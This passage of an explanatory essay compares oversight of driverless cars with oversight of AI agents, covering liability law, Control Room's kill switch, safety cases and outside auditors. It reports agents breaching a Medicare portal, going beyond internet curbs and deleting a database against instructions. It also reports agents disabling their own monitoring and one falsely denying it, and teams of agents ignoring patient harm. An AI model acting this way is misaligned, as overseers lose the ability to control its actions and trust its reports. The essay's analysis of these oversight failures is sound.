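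Britain's reporting rules are stricter, at least on paper. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it must provide, and the individuals responsible can be jailed for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Separate inspectors will investigate crashes to find their causes, without assigning blame. If Cruise had left the dragging out of its reports under such a law, the omission could have been a crime, though the company could defend itself by proving it had taken all reasonable precautions.

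### Duties without the means to fulfil them

British insurers will have to pay when a car causes a crash while driving itself, but they may not be able to tell whether the car or a person was driving, because the manufacturer controls the data. In a consultation that began in December 2025, the government said it would consider making companies share this data with insurers, according to Traffic Technology Today. Until sharing is required, an insurer may have to negotiate for the data with the company from which it later hopes to recover the money.

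Germany had a similar problem with the keeper, who must store data about a car somebody else designed. The Bundestag committee that worked on the 2021 law dealt with this by requiring the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store the data. The manufacturer must also explain the privacy settings in clear, simple language. This is better than demanding more of the keeper, because only the manufacturer can carry out the technical duty.

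The British Act can require a company to nominate one person to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an offence over that information, the nominee commits it too, even if engineers in another department hid the facts. The Act protects nominees by requiring their consent and by giving a defence to those who took all reasonable precautions. A junior employee might still find it hard to refuse, and would need access to those engineers' records to check the information properly.

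Other parts of the Act match duties more closely to what people know. A user keeps the immunity if they could not reasonably have known that ministers had suspended the car's authorisation. Ministers can require police forces and councils to report incidents, but only using information they obtain in their normal work. This is fair to the councils, but a pattern of near misses could go unreported if nobody's job includes looking for one.

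Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport and licenses its taxis, knows the streets well but has limited power over driverless cars. The national government decides whether companies may test them there, and TfL has no say. The government also issues permits for driverless passenger services, but needs TfL's consent to do so. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends giving TfL the power to license and regulate these services. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but by October it had not said when it would publish this.

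## How is oversight divided for AI agents?

Transport for London knows which streets a driverless taxi will use, but a website's owner may not know that an AI agent is using the site until something goes wrong. Baum and colleagues distinguish AI agents from systems that only answer questions or ask permission at each step. An agent plans a procedure, splits a large goal into smaller ones, uses tools such as a web browser, and may work with other agents.

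### The parties around an agent

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to reschedule appointments. A developer trained the underlying model. An application builder wrote the agent's standing instructions and connected it to a calendar that another company provides. The clinic deploys the agent, a receptionist uses it, and an outside auditor may examine it. The table shows what each party can typically do, although contracts vary.

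| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own tests, and customers' requests if it runs the model itself | The model's behaviour for every customer | A customer's access to the model |
| Application builder | The agent's instructions and logs | The instructions, the tools and when the agent must ask a person | The application |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own tool | What the tool accepts and from whom | The agent's access to that tool |
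| Deploying organisation | Its own records, and any logs the builder shares | The agent's tasks and permissions, and who supervises it | Its own use of the agent |
| User | The conversation and some of the results | The request | The current task |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Nothing directly | Usually nothing |

No single party overseeing an AI agent sees everything. If the agent cancels the wrong appointment, the calendar company can see the cancellation but not the reason for it. The receptionist can read the agent's explanation but may not check it against the calendar. The developer could correct the underlying fault for every customer but may never hear about the mistake. A developer that has released the model for anyone to download cannot see or stop the agent at all.

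The builder and the clinic correspond roughly to the provider and deployer in EU law. The table doesn't include the patient whose appointment disappeared or the owner of any other website the agent visits.

### Approving each action or setting limits

The receptionist could approve every change, but on a busy morning they would be no more able to check each one properly than the hiring manager with 300 scores to check.

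Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that most disputes about human oversight confuse a human in the loop, who approves each action, with a human on the loop. In Ghanem's version of the second arrangement, people set an "action envelope" in advance, which specifies what the machine may do and within what bounds, and check a sample of its actions afterwards. Ghanem separates three human roles:

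- The operator performs or approves individual actions, and needs the skill, information and time to judge each one.
- The supervisor adjusts the envelope within an agreed policy, watches the machine at work and can halt it.
- The accountable owner decides what the system is for, sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. This person should be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

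The suitable arrangement depends on how much harm a wrong action could do, whether someone can undo it, how quickly it has to happen, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important. A security program may block a suspicious source of traffic by itself if the block expires automatically, but a person should approve changes to the code that controls who can log in. The clinic's agent might be free to move a routine appointment by a day but need approval to cancel an urgent one. Some decisions always belong to people, including whether to change the envelope or disable a safety control.

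If the independent check is another AI model, Ghanem proposes testing whether it shares the first model's blind spots. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the first model's errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted from other sources. A checker that misses 20% of the first model's errors and 5% of the planted ones has a ratio of 4, so it is much less useful than its performance on planted errors suggests.

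Ghanem's framework is conceptual, was written for software security and is not accompanied by any new experiment. It also leaves each organisation to decide how much harm or delay is acceptable. But it gives a good reason not to require human approval for every action. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities. Requiring a person to approve each step would have slowed them for little benefit.

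Baum and colleagues list four weak points in setting limits in advance: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A person may set the wrong limits, the instructions given to the agent may not fully capture them, the agent may break them, or the later review may miss the problem. They argue that the person who set the limits must answer for the outcome even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for a clinic manager who chose the limits, but harsh on a receptionist who only accepted the builder's defaults.

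### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. Each team had eight programmers and a project manager that divided the work into eight parts. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

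In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

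Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, as in the human monitoring experiments. Because each programmer kept to its own part, often no agent ran the finished program on real data. On average, an agent noticed the harm to patients in only 27% of the ordinary teams' runs. Agents that noticed the harm were less likely than an agent working alone to fix it, and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Keeping to an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but here it left no agent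 in charge of the whole program.

The researchers tried several remedies, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work. Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A safety lead and a safety specification did better. The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The project manager wrote and shared the safety specification before work began.

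The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second task was to build a program to recommend news articles, where safety meant avoiding misinformation.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis task | Share of that gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing | Gain in news task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
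| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. With a lead, agents tested the whole program more often and fixed the problems they found. The specification hardly changed how often they tested, but made them more cautious in their own parts of the program. This difference may be why using both was the most reliable.

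The evidence that a lead alone helps is mixed, since the gain in the news task was too small to distinguish from chance. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap in that task. The experiment assigned the arrangements at random, so it can show that they changed the safety score, but it cannot prove that testing and fixing caused the change. The sepsis score also rewards excessive caution, because a program that treated every patient would score 100% for safety. The results are therefore better evidence of which goal a team gives up under pressure than of how well it builds software.

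### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user, when the users had to share a scarce resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The study compared separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

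In every setting, the coordinator did better than separate agents that could message one another. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result for the computing budget, compared with 30% for the separate agents. In the software queue, the figures were 92% and 81%. In group orders and bookings, it honoured one user's particular request about twice as often.

Paliskara and colleagues found that, with the computing budget, many agents in larger groups never did anything. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models' agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. In the group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, so a diagram of the group would have shown a working line of communication, but in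 a third to a half of cases that agent had not yet read the request when it ordered.

In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another did better than those that could, perhaps because both groups could already read shared patient notes. In scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the urgent patients whom the Opus 5 group failed to help, so missing information was often not the problem. Clearer instructions, such as to book a same-day visit before ending the call, raised the group's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

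Appointing a lead improved results for the computing budget, but letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 groups had failed, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% when nothing was changed.

The scenarios were designed to make users' requests compete, so they do not measure how often real agents interfere with one another. A clinic can appoint a coordinator for its own agents, but nobody can appoint one for agents that belong to competing companies.

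### Two failures in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Later that month, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

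At least two layers failed, because the controls on the agent did not keep it out of a system it had no permission to use, and the government lacked the information it needed to investigate for about three months. Police and bystanders could see some of the Cruise crash because it happened on a public street, but a data breach may leave no sign except in computer logs, so outsiders depend even more on the company's own reporting. The delay is harmful even if the effects are minor, because the owner of the data needs an early report to check that they are.

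The second failure, which OpenAI described in October, involved two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

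In Baum and colleagues' terms, this could be a failure of specification, if the instructions were too vague, or of compliance, if the agents ignored a clear limit. Over-persistence could explain why an agent removes an obstacle to its task. It explains the false denial less well, although an agent can also misreport its own work without intending to deceive. In either case, an agent's own report is poor evidence of whether its monitoring still works. Ghanem's rule that only people may disable a control would have covered both cases, but a written rule is not enough unless the agent also lacks the access needed to break it.

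### Who can stop the model?

In November, OpenAI announced a system for halting models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job that generates output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job receives an identification number from Control Room. A job that runs agents must also have an approved safety case.
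2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it notifies Control Room, and the software refuses the job's further requests.

The model's output stops within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay comes from temporarily storing recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. The switch is also outside the code of individual research jobs, which changes often. This separation makes the switch harder for an agent to tamper with, and it resembles the design of the rover whose neural network could not operate the motors directly.

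But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system decides to stop the job. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that a human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. This caused confusion about whether it should have stopped, and someone stopped it by hand only after about two and a half hours, more than 250 times Control Room's limit. A faster switch would have saved most of that time only if the reviewer had known to use it or an automatic system had used it first, and halting a model does not undo what an agent has already done.

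### Safety cases, reviews and outside auditors

The September run already had a safety case, which, according to OpenAI, assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong, so the safety case failed, as a contract between components does when its assumptions do not hold. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and added two independent layers of blocking controls.

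OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It calls fully rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict. This description is more honest than treating the current documents as proof of safety, but the approval a job needs from Control Room therefore relies on a kind of argument that is still immature.

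In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out one review before staff begin using a research model and another before the public does. Training now takes place without live internet access. Once staff use a model, they can connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on real-time monitoring, so the first review is important even if the public never gets the model. Reviews can lead to delays. Beaumont reports that in September OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

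The people who make these decisions mostly work for the company. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An internal group can have excellent information, but it answers to the managers whose plans it may need to block.

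Outside auditors are meant to help with oversight. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, examining, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for undermining safeguards and whether anyone could detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

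The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of auditors but objects that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them the same access as employees. The limit on employees' statements matters most where the records are incomplete, because staff may be the only people who know what is missing. The right to describe what OpenAI withheld is a useful partial remedy because it lets readers know where the evidence has gaps.

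On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there is a common standard to audit against. Like the audit offices that Bovens describes, they would have to leave it to another body to impose any consequences.

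### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

A regulator can narrow a driverless taxi's operational design domain by removing certain roads, as California did. An agent with a web browser and the ability to write code has no comparable domain. An action envelope can limit which systems the agent may use, but not which situations it will meet there. Good results in one kind of work also do little to predict results in another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task and the smallest in the news task.

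A taxi company usually controls the cars, the remote staff and the software updates, so one order can stop the whole fleet. An agent can act within minutes on systems belonging to many organisations in several countries, and perhaps none of those organisations can stop it everywhere. The clinic can withdraw its agent's access to the calendar, but it cannot correct a message the agent has already sent to a hospital or retrieve data that another company has copied. Australia could not have ordered changes to an agent it did not know about.

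The most important difference is that AI agents can affect their own oversight. The Austin taxi could send its remote agent a misleading question, but it could not rewrite the company's monitoring software. Agents that write and run code sometimes work on the same computers as their monitoring software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some models used only inside the company because they might circumvent oversight there. Engineers therefore have to guard against agents changing their monitors during ordinary tasks, as well as against common-cause failures.

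In one respect, agents are easier to control than vehicles, because people can often undo an agent's actions but cannot undo a collision with a pedestrian. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which an agent deleted a company's working database despite an instruction not to change anything. The company recovered the data from a backup, and the platform's owner then separated test data from live data and made changes easier to reverse. However, a backup does not help when an agent has exposed someone's medical records.
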